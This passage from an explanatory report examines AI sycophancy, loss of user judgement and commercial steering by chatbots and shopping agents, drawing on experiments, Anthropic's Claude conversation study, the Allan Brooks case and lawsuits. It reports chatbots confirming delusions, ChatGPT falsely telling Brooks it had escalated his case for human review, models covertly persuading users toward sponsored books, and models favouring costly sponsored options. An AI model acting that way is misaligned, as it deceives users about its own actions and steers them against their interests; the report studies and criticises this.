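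In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people in the United States recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version of the model had instructions to treat the participant's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who talked with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour.

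The effects were larger when participants only imagined a dispute and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not noticeably weaken its effect on their judgement.

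These experiments compared a flattering AI with a harshly critical one. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the critical version had to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the harsh criticism rather than the flattery. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

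*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Cheng's, did include a neutral version. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Flattery may matter mainly because it replaces criticism. People who would otherwise have asked a frank friend lose a push to apologise, but those who would have asked nobody may lose very little.

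### Whether people stop asking others

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 592 participants, after one conversation with a model about a personal problem, to imagine discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had talked with the flattering model expected to work slightly harder to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

A three-week trial with 1,364 Americans tested whether this lasts. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering model than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering model were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points against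 5.70. However, they spent about as much time with other people and felt about as well understood by them, and the researchers found no loss of intellectual humility. The model kept no memory between conversations, so the trial doesn't show how a year with an assistant that remembers everything would affect people.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives the best evidence that flattering advice can still help. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's initial leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations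 closer together with the chatbot than without it. The chatbot also improved participants' accuracy when there was a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people extract the information from the advice and discount the flattery. Consistent with this, regular AI users moved further from their initial leanings than other people did. A chatbot instructed to flatter more moderated choices less, but even it did not make them more extreme than they were when people decided alone.

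The result held for both moral and factual decisions, so it is a serious objection to the idea that sycophancy always entrenches people's views. It is less reassuring about quarrels, because an assistant can tell an investor something new about index funds but has only one side's account of a quarrel.

### How much flattery people want

Cheng and colleagues found that people liked the flattering model better. In the conversations about real conflicts, they rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

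But people don't seem to want ever more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary model with versions instructed to flatter or to put accuracy first. When simulated users pressed the models to change their answers, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time and the ordinary one 59.6%. Real users nevertheless found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, but they rated the flattering version no higher than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found their more flattering chatbot slightly less useful.

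Companies that follow user ratings therefore have little reason to make assistants either more sycophantic or franker than they are. In Naveed and Fain's short tasks, flattery did no obvious harm. Participants changed their opinions about as often with every version, and their emails were equally good.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Experiments cannot show how often people hand over their judgement in everyday use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors worked at outside institutions.

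They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them, without their noticing, into a ranking of economic needs above nature that they don't really believe in. Or the person might know the facts and what they value but, short of time, have the assistant write a public comment that misstates their position.

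This definition covers more than manipulation, because an honest mistake can also leave someone with a false belief. It describes what happens in a particular situation, not a permanent loss of ability.

A user's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. Another Claude model rated each conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives the rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it. The last column covers conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted against their values.

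| Kind of distortion | What happens in severe cases | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

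Severe cases are rare, but at these rates a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so by confirming what they already suspected, particularly about what other people were thinking, and seldom by making things up. In some severe cases, users took technical glitches or coincidences at work as proof that someone was watching them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Many of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation. In cases involving values, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them.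 In cases involving actions, it wrote the full text of romantic messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions such as to wait three or four hours first.

The researchers also measured four "amplifying factors", which don't disempower users by themselves but may make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. Severe attachment to the chatbot appeared in one in 1,200, severe dependence on it in one in 2,500, and extreme deference to its authority in one in 3,900. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Disempowerment potential and signs of actual disempowerment were both more common in conversations where these factors were more severe.

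### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues assessed users' opinions using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Ratings were lower when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent the messages it wrote. Some of these users regretted it immediately, writing "it wasn't me", "you made me do stupid things" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The lower ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified such cases partly by looking for expressions of regret. They don't show that most people who follow Claude's advice come to regret it.

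Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, even when they seemed to have acted on those beliefs. This is understandable, because a person who sends a bad message sees the reply, but someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them may never find evidence they would accept against it. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of the users with the most distorted beliefs.

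In the same sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued gradually over several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Fewer users may also have complained about simple failures as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

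### How far to trust the figures

Automatic classification is especially risky when the thing it looks for is rare. The rate of severe cases of distorted beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of these 1,140 cases would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement.

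The category for users who submit to Claude's authority wrongly included people who had told Claude to call *them* "Master". Missed cases are harder to find. The initial filter discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and a Claude model that gives flattering answers may also fail to flag them when grading. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed anyone who regretted a decision later and never told Claude. They regard their figures for actual disempowerment as a likely lower bound. That may be right, but false positives could make the figures too high.

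Another problem is that the company was studying its own product. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research projects at OpenAI, warns in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good. This study is less open to that suspicion than most, since it reports an unwelcome trend and the researchers published their classification instructions for others to use. Outsiders still can't inspect the conversations, for good privacy reasons, and the rates may differ for other chatbots. The study is much better evidence that these patterns exist than of how common they are.

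### Allan Brooks

Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe Allan Brooks as a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history. He started by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He had doubts and repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real. ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that it was.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses, with Brooks's permission, over a million words of transcripts of his conversations with ChatGPT. For nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT reinforced Brooks's belief that the fate of the world depended on him. It told him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to alert the US National Security Agency. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

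When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked whether that was true, it answered that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later, it wrote that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

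ChatGPT had no basis for these claims, because it can't start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. When Brooks finally sought an outside check, the chatbot falsely assured him that one was under way. He was sceptical enough to write to OpenAI's support team himself. After an automated exchange, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he protested that he was reporting psychological harm, he received a general message about chatbots' mistakes and a suggestion to give bad answers a thumbs-down.

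Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. According to Fortune (2025), Adler believes the company could have caught some of this behaviour as it happened. OpenAI has since announced changes to help ChatGPT detect signs of distress, and says it will keep improving the responses with advice from mental health experts.

One case can't show how often this happens, or whether Brooks would have become convinced of something similar without ChatGPT. But the transcripts show that he tried many times to test his belief by asking ChatGPT, the one source that kept confirming it.

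### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of coaching people to commit suicide while "pretending to be their fake friend". The states are suing under consumer protection laws and accuse the company of recklessly pursuing profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

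OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It said that no system can be perfect, that it would keep adding safeguards, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and the company also faces dozens of private suits. All these claims remain allegations. The experiments make the states' account of how trust forms plausible, but evidence that flattery makes people trust a chatbot doesn't establish that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to exploit that trust, or that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

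### Is it manipulation if the user asks for it?

Anthropic argues that the users in its study are "not being passively manipulated". They ask what to do, request the message and usually accept it with little resistance. Nobody is steering them towards someone else's goal, since flattery mostly pushes people in the direction they were already going. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation also requires someone who intends to hide the influence, and there may be no such person. Adults are also entitled to comfort, and someone who wants to hear after a bad day that the boss was unfair isn't a victim.

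This argument is convincing when people want comfort and know that they are getting it. But many seem to want an honest opinion instead. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", about as often, according to the preprint, as people who had received criticism. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" presumably wants to be told if they are, and has not consented to hearing that they are right whatever they did.

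Consent also depends on users' judgement, which flattery may be weakening. A new user can check the assistant's advice against their own judgement. After months of confirmation, both that judgement and their confidence in it may come partly from the assistant. If flattery has distorted how users judge the assistant, their continued approval is poor evidence that they would approve if they saw the situation clearly. The watch lover's approval of his new tastes raised the same problem.

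Definitions that don't require intent handle these cases better. Klenk's test would be whether the assistant agreed in order to show the user good reasons, and an assistant that agreed because agreement had earned high ratings in training fails it. A company that knows this and continues to train on the same ratings looks like Marcia Baron's reckless manipulator. On these accounts, it is reasonable to call automatic agreement manipulation when the user asked for an honest judgement, though it would be a stretch to say the same of sympathy given to a user who asked for it.

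### Relying on an expert

People routinely defer to the judgement of doctors, lawyers and mechanics. Sharma and colleagues accept that a doctor has a similar power over a patient, because the doctor controls prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Ethical training and a duty to respect the patient's autonomy limit that power, and the patient can get a second opinion.

Such reliance is reasonable because the doctor's answer depends on the patient's condition. A doctor who told every patient that they were healthy would often be right, but the verdict would be worthless. The assistant's agreement that the colleague was hostile was likewise worthless, because the assistant would have agreed even if the colleague had not been hostile.

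The kind of decision people hand over also matters. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS hasn't lost control over where they go. Likewise, a patient who lets the doctor choose an antibiotic can still decide whether a painful treatment is worth a few more months of life. Some users in the Claude study had given up decisions like the one about treatment, such as whether to end a relationship, and a few asked whether to shower or eat first.

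The homeowner can sensibly let an assistant compare three insurance policies, as they might let a broker. If they suspect flattery, they can start a new conversation, say that policy A looks bad, and see whether the assistant agrees with that too.

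## Controlling which options users see

A homeowner who asks an assistant to compare insurance policies relies on it to mention all of them. If it leaves out policy C, the homeowner may buy policy A even though the assistant never lied to, threatened or flattered them.

Shopkeepers and newspaper editors have always influenced people by choosing what to show them. Online systems can make that choice separately for each person.

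### A cafeteria rearranged for every customer

In Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria, every customer sees the same dish at eye level. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria were arranged differently for each customer. This would be hard with physical shelves, but websites and apps do it all the time. Susser calls the result an "adaptive choice architecture". To influence what a person decides, the system selects and frames options using what it has recorded about their preferences, hopes and weaknesses.

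*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) treats this use of data as a way of regulating behaviour by design. It is mainly about systems that guide people's own decisions rather than decide for them. According to the paper, these systems find correlations that nobody could otherwise observe and use them to direct people's attention where the designer wants it. A hypernudge is a series of nudges that changes with feedback. If a shopper ignores a "bestseller" badge, the site can try a discount, then a different photograph, and keep whatever works on that shopper.

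Susser also explains why people seldom notice. Once they are used to a tool, they stop paying attention to it and focus on what they are doing with it. In Martin Heidegger's example, someone hammering thinks about the nail and not the hammer, until the hammer breaks. Similarly, a person looking for somewhere to eat thinks about the restaurants on the screen, not about how the app picked them. A biased list never interrupts them the way a broken hammer would, because it loads quickly and every restaurant on it may be good.

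Susser concludes that people are deeply susceptible to manipulation by such systems. But an influence that people don't notice can still be weak, so experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is.

### Ranking and defaults

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* includes a test of ranking on its own. In early 2026, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each picked one book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, believing they would receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so a reader who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

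One group used an ordinary search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results, and 22.4% of this group chose a sponsored book, which is not reliably different from chance. Another group talked with a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and neutral descriptions. In that group, 26.8% chose a sponsored book, which is above chance but not reliably higher than with the search page.

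Order alone had little effect, although companies compete hard for the top of a page. These participants could look through five or ten books in a moment. Ranking matters far more when it determines which items reach the first page. The experiment didn't test this, because every book displayed had already matched the participant's request.

A default can be stronger than a high ranking because it takes effect if the user does nothing. Subscriptions that renew automatically work this way. The company can change what the subscriber is buying and announce it by email, and anyone who doesn't read the email, or reads it and sees no better alternative, accepts the change by doing nothing.

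### Microsoft and the plan without Copilot

Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, is suing Microsoft over a default of this kind. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Australian Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, on 31 October 2024. The yearly price of the Personal plan rose 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan rose 29%, from A$139 to A$179.

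In two emails and a blog post, Microsoft announced the change to about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal. According to the ACCC, these messages gave subscribers the impression that their only options were to pay more for a plan with Copilot or cancel. But Microsoft also offered "Classic" plans, which kept the existing features at the old price. To find them, a subscriber had to open their account settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The ACCC learned of this largely from customers' reports, and also drew on Reddit discussions.

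The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plans to keep more people on the expensive ones. Its chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, believes that many customers would have chosen Classic if they had known about it.

The Australian law firm Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) summarises Microsoft's defence. The company admits that neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned Classic. It argues that subscribers expect software to keep changing, and that Classic was a temporary "retention offer" for people who were already leaving. It also notes that the emails explained how to manage or cancel a subscription, and that another blog post in January 2025 mentioned the Classic plans.

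The point about retention offers has some merit, since companies don't normally advertise the discounts they keep for customers who threaten to leave. But Classic was essentially these customers' existing plan at its existing price. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle, because a message that lists someone's choices but omits a much cheaper one can mislead even if the company mentions that option elsewhere.

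Microsoft had filed its defence by July 2026, and no ruling has been reported since. The court can impose a penalty of up to A$50 million for each breach, or more if the company's gains or turnover justify it. Italy and Britain are investigating the same change. Italy's competition authority began in June, as PYMNTS reported, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed on 27 July 2026. The CMA has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year, according to its *Microsoft* (2026).

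After the ACCC sued, Microsoft wrote to customers again. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports that customers could switch to Classic and receive a refund, or do nothing and keep their current plan. The number who switched would be evidence of how many had wanted the cheaper plan, but it would probably be an underestimate because the more expensive plan was still the default.

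People at Microsoft, not an AI system, chose what to put in these emails, and Copilot was only the product being sold. But the case shows how a company can keep an option formally available while most customers never see it. The ACCC can put the emails before a judge, but a chatbot's advice differs from user to user and would not show that it had left out a plan.

### From a list to a single recommendation

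A traveller who finds a hotel on the first page of search results can see that there are more pages, and can sort all the results by price. When a chatbot recommends one hotel, the traveller doesn't see the others and can't tell whether the system compared 400 hotels or took the first it found. If the traveller asks for alternatives, the same system selects those too.

*Straight to the Product* (2026) tracked what people did after ChatGPT or Google's Gemini named a product. About 2.07% of these answers led to a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% in an earlier week. Searches for the product's name became about 24 times as common, but visits to the store as a whole rose only 2.8-fold. People went directly to the item the assistant had named. Product visits rose more after ChatGPT's answers (2.2 percentage points) than after Gemini's (1.0).

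These figures don't prove that the assistants created the demand. Someone who asks about a particular pair of headphones might have looked at them anyway, and 98% of the answers led to no such visit. But when people did follow up an answer, the assistant's shortlist seems to have replaced some of the browsing that might have led them to other options.

### Sponsored recommendations in conversation

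The e-book experiment also tested chatbots that argued for the sponsored books. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose those books. A second version used the same instruction, but participants received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In a third, the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
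|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. In the version with open-ended persuasion, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. The warning and labels helped people detect the promotion, but the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. A label that marks a book's promotion as paid doesn't identify which sentences in the conversation are there because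 of the payment.

The five models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were about equally persuasive. They praised nearly every sponsored book, but praise did not predict who would choose one. The best predictors were caveats and warnings about the other books, and flat descriptions that gave readers little reason to want them. On average, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Because the models chose these tactics during each conversation, the tactics may not have caused readers' choices. Still, the finding suggests that a system can narrow users' choices without removing any options, by making most of them sound dull.

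Participants were not obviously worse off. They could exchange their book for $1, and those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed the promotion and offered the exchange again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1.2 points in the search group, but most people who had kept their book still wanted it.

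That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random from titles that matched the request, so a sponsored book was as likely as any other to suit the reader. Insurers don't pay commissions at random, and homeowners can't judge flood cover by how much they look forward to it, as readers might judge a book.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google

ChatGPT has carried advertising since February 2026. The number of advertisers grew at least fivefold between late August and October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI says it sells ads in 89 countries.

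According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), OpenAI matches ads to users with a customised language model that works out what someone wants from several turns of the conversation, runs an auction among advertisers and places the resulting ads. In October, OpenAI announced another ad format, with pictures of products in use (*Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026) shows grocery ads on a phone). *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) explains that these ads appear while the user waits for ChatGPT to finish a task. The first tests were to take place during image generation.

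OpenAI promises to label these ads clearly and keep them separate from the image, and says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the company checks whether a conversation is suitable for advertising, to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable people and out of other sensitive contexts.

Google has also put ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. The ads came to desktop computers in May 2025 and to 11 more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

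OpenAI is right to promise that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers. If the answers are independent of the ads, ChatGPT resembles the chatbot in the experiment that merely showed a sponsored book first, which had little effect. The danger in the experiment came from a model that both advised users and sold to them. Users can't tell which kind they are using, but an outsider could test OpenAI's promise by asking ChatGPT the same questions about a product before and after its maker starts advertising.

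The promise protects users much less in OpenAI's "Sponsored Agents", where the conversation itself is the advertisement. People who understand this can treat the agent like a salesperson, but labels had only a weak effect in the e-book experiment, which gives some reason to doubt that they will.

### What purchasing agents buy

A purchasing agent can do all the comparing for the user, and it could be biased even if no seller had paid its provider.

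For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test how AI agents choose products. They showed agents a page with eight products of one kind, such as fitness watches or toothpaste, in two rows of four, and asked them to buy one that would suit a typical person. Across thousands of trials, the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges.

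All three of the main models preferred the top row. They differed on columns: GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. To compare these biases with the effect of price, the researchers fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score U and the agent picks product j with probability

P(j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)).

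For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and price lowered the score by 1.623 times its natural logarithm. If a seller multiplies the price by k, the score falls by 1.623 × ln k. This cancels the advantage of the top row when

k = exp(1.224/1.623) ≈ 2.1.

A seller who moved up a row could therefore roughly double the price and still sell as much to this agent. The figure was similar for GPT-4.1, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash the same move offset a price increase of only about 17%. The doubling shouldn't be taken too literally, because the researchers tested only moderate price changes.

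The table shows what other changes would do to a product that an agent normally picks 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose advertised products, which helps their users. But they were much more likely to choose products the shop endorsed, and the shop also decides which products appear in the top row. Telling an agent to ignore position did little to reduce its position bias. Replacing the web page with a plain list of product data also made little difference, so the bias doesn't come from how the page looks.

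*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, also gave the sellers agents. In a simulated market, agents for up to 100 customers searched among as many as 300 businesses for restaurants or building contractors, asked questions, received offers and paid. An order had value to a customer only if it included everything they wanted. For example, a meal that normally cost $20 was worth $40 to the customer if the restaurant also had the parking they had asked for, and nothing if it didn't. Paying $20 for the meal therefore left the customer either $20 better off or $20 worse off.

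Some agents came close to the best possible result when their search tool returned the three best matches. With an ordinary search tool, they did worse when it returned more businesses. Increasing the number of results from three to a hundred cut customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

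They also tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimated that this gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good offers, so an insurer in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from offering a better policy.

### The price of a sentence

Sellers write most of what an agent reads about their products. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the purchasing agents, without inventing any features. Three quarters of these rewrites made no significant difference, but some produced large gains. One phone case gained 23.6 percentage points of market share with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

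Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such wording is worth. They showed seven models two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. Then they raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. If a sentence is worth 20%, a seller who adds it can charge $120 for headphones that are no better than a rival's $100 pair, and the model will recommend the two equally often.

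Six kinds of wording looked equally strong when the prices were equal, each winning at least 95% of the time, but their hidden prices ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. One of the most valuable contained no information that the rival's description lacked. The favoured product's description included the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", and the rival's included "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". By contrast, a claim that 10,000 customers have chosen a product would be a fair reason to prefer it if true, but the agents could not check it.

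Most of the models in these studies are old by late 2026, and some of the mistakes have been disappearing. When one of several identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in 25%, while the later GPT-4.1 failed about 9% of the time when a price was only slightly lower. Other biases change but persist. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a newer kind of model that outputs a probability for each choice instead of text. It resisted most of the sentences but not the strongest claims about popularity. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most of this research tests models through developers' interfaces, so the assistants that consumers use may behave differently.

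### When sellers pay the agent's provider

An agent's biases, such as a preference for products in the top row, can cancel out over many purchases because the top row will sometimes hold the best product, but a commission biases the choice in the same direction every time.

Models seem to comply when an operator steers them towards a sponsored option. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, after an operator's instructions gently favoured it. The low regard for "Sponsored" tags in the mock shop doesn't protect users from this, because those tags came from the shop, while these instructions come from the company that runs the agent.

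The provider's incentive to steer users depends on how it earns its money. Suppose the commission on a sale through the homeowner's agent is 5% of the first year's premium, and that policy A costs $1,000 and policy C costs $900. If only A's insurer pays a commission, the provider earns $50 from a sale of A and nothing from a sale of C. If every insurer pays it, the gap shrinks to $5, but the provider still earns slightly more when its users overpay. If every insurer instead paid the same flat fee per sale, the provider would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. It would still earn more when people buy a new policy than when they keep the one they have, and it would have a reason to leave out insurers that refuse to pay.

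Charging users a subscription avoids most of this conflict of interest, though a provider can also take payments from sellers. Human brokers have the same conflict, but a broker who always recommends the same insurer may become known for it, whereas an agent's provider could favour an insurer only for customers who seem unlikely to compare prices.

### How agents can widen choice

There is a good case that purchasing agents will leave most people with more usable options. Few people read more than a handful of product pages before giving up, but an agent can read hundreds. It can also ask sellers about things that aren't on their websites. In the simulated market, even with an imperfect search tool, agents from the leading companies did better than a customer who chose the cheapest restaurant serving the right dishes without knowing about its other facilities.

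Agents could also get past many dark patterns, such as tedious cancellation processes, because software doesn't get tired. An agent told to keep a subscription as cheap as possible might well have clicked "Cancel subscription" and found Microsoft's Classic plan on the next page. The "Only X remaining" tags in the mock shop, which hurry people into buying, had no positive effect on any of the three models. However, in tests by Buecheler and colleagues, the sentence "Only a few left in stock" did help a product when the two products were otherwise the same.

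OpenAI argues that even ads can help people find "options they might not have found otherwise". Some early figures from advertisers fit this claim. The wellness brand Dose found that 67% of the extra purchases its ChatGPT ads generated came from new customers. Small, lesser-known firms may benefit most from reaching people who weren't already buying their products. But these figures don't show that the products suit new customers better than what they would otherwise have bought.

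Users can also defend themselves quite easily by asking for a table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a request of about thirty tokens cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. This probably works because a table puts the cheaper flight beside the sponsored one. But users will only ask for a table if they suspect manipulation or already prefer that format.

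### Measuring the gain or loss, and policy C

Pettit's standard is a better way to judge whether assistants widen or narrow people's choice than counting the policies on sale, because it includes only options that people understand and know they can take.

A researcher could apply this standard by recruiting people who need insurance and randomly giving them an ordinary search engine, an independent assistant or an assistant that earns commissions. The researcher would then ask which suitable policies they know of and whether each one covers the risks they face, before showing them the whole market and counting how many want to switch. If people with an assistant knew of more suitable policies and fewer wanted to switch than in the search engine group, the assistant would have produced a net gain in usable choice. If they were just as satisfied at first but more of them wanted to switch after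 seeing the whole market, the assistant would have narrowed their choice without their noticing. The e-book experiment was similar, but its participants learned which books were sponsored, not which better books they had missed.

An experiment of this kind would miss slower effects on the market. In the mock shop, agents never bought some brands of stapler. If millions of people used the same few models, sellers whose products those models don't buy might go out of business, and their products would then be unavailable even to people who shop for themselves.

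The owner of the house by the river might never see policy C, even if nobody decided to hide it. C's insurer may describe its cover in words that the agent's search doesn't match, or take a minute to reply when A's insurer takes a second. Policy C may also be listed in the bottom row, or have a plain description next to a policy advertised as having 100,000 satisfied customers. In every case, the agent tells the owner that it has compared the market and found a good policy, but shows only A.

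A user who says that the policy must cover floods is much safer. The newer models in the mock shop almost never ignored an explicit requirement such as a budget, colour or brand, and flood cover is the same kind of requirement. But the homeowner who most needs help assumes that all home insurance covers floods, and so would never think to mention it. An assistant that asks this homeowner how far the house is from the river adds an option, even though C was on sale the whole time.

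## What the law prohibits

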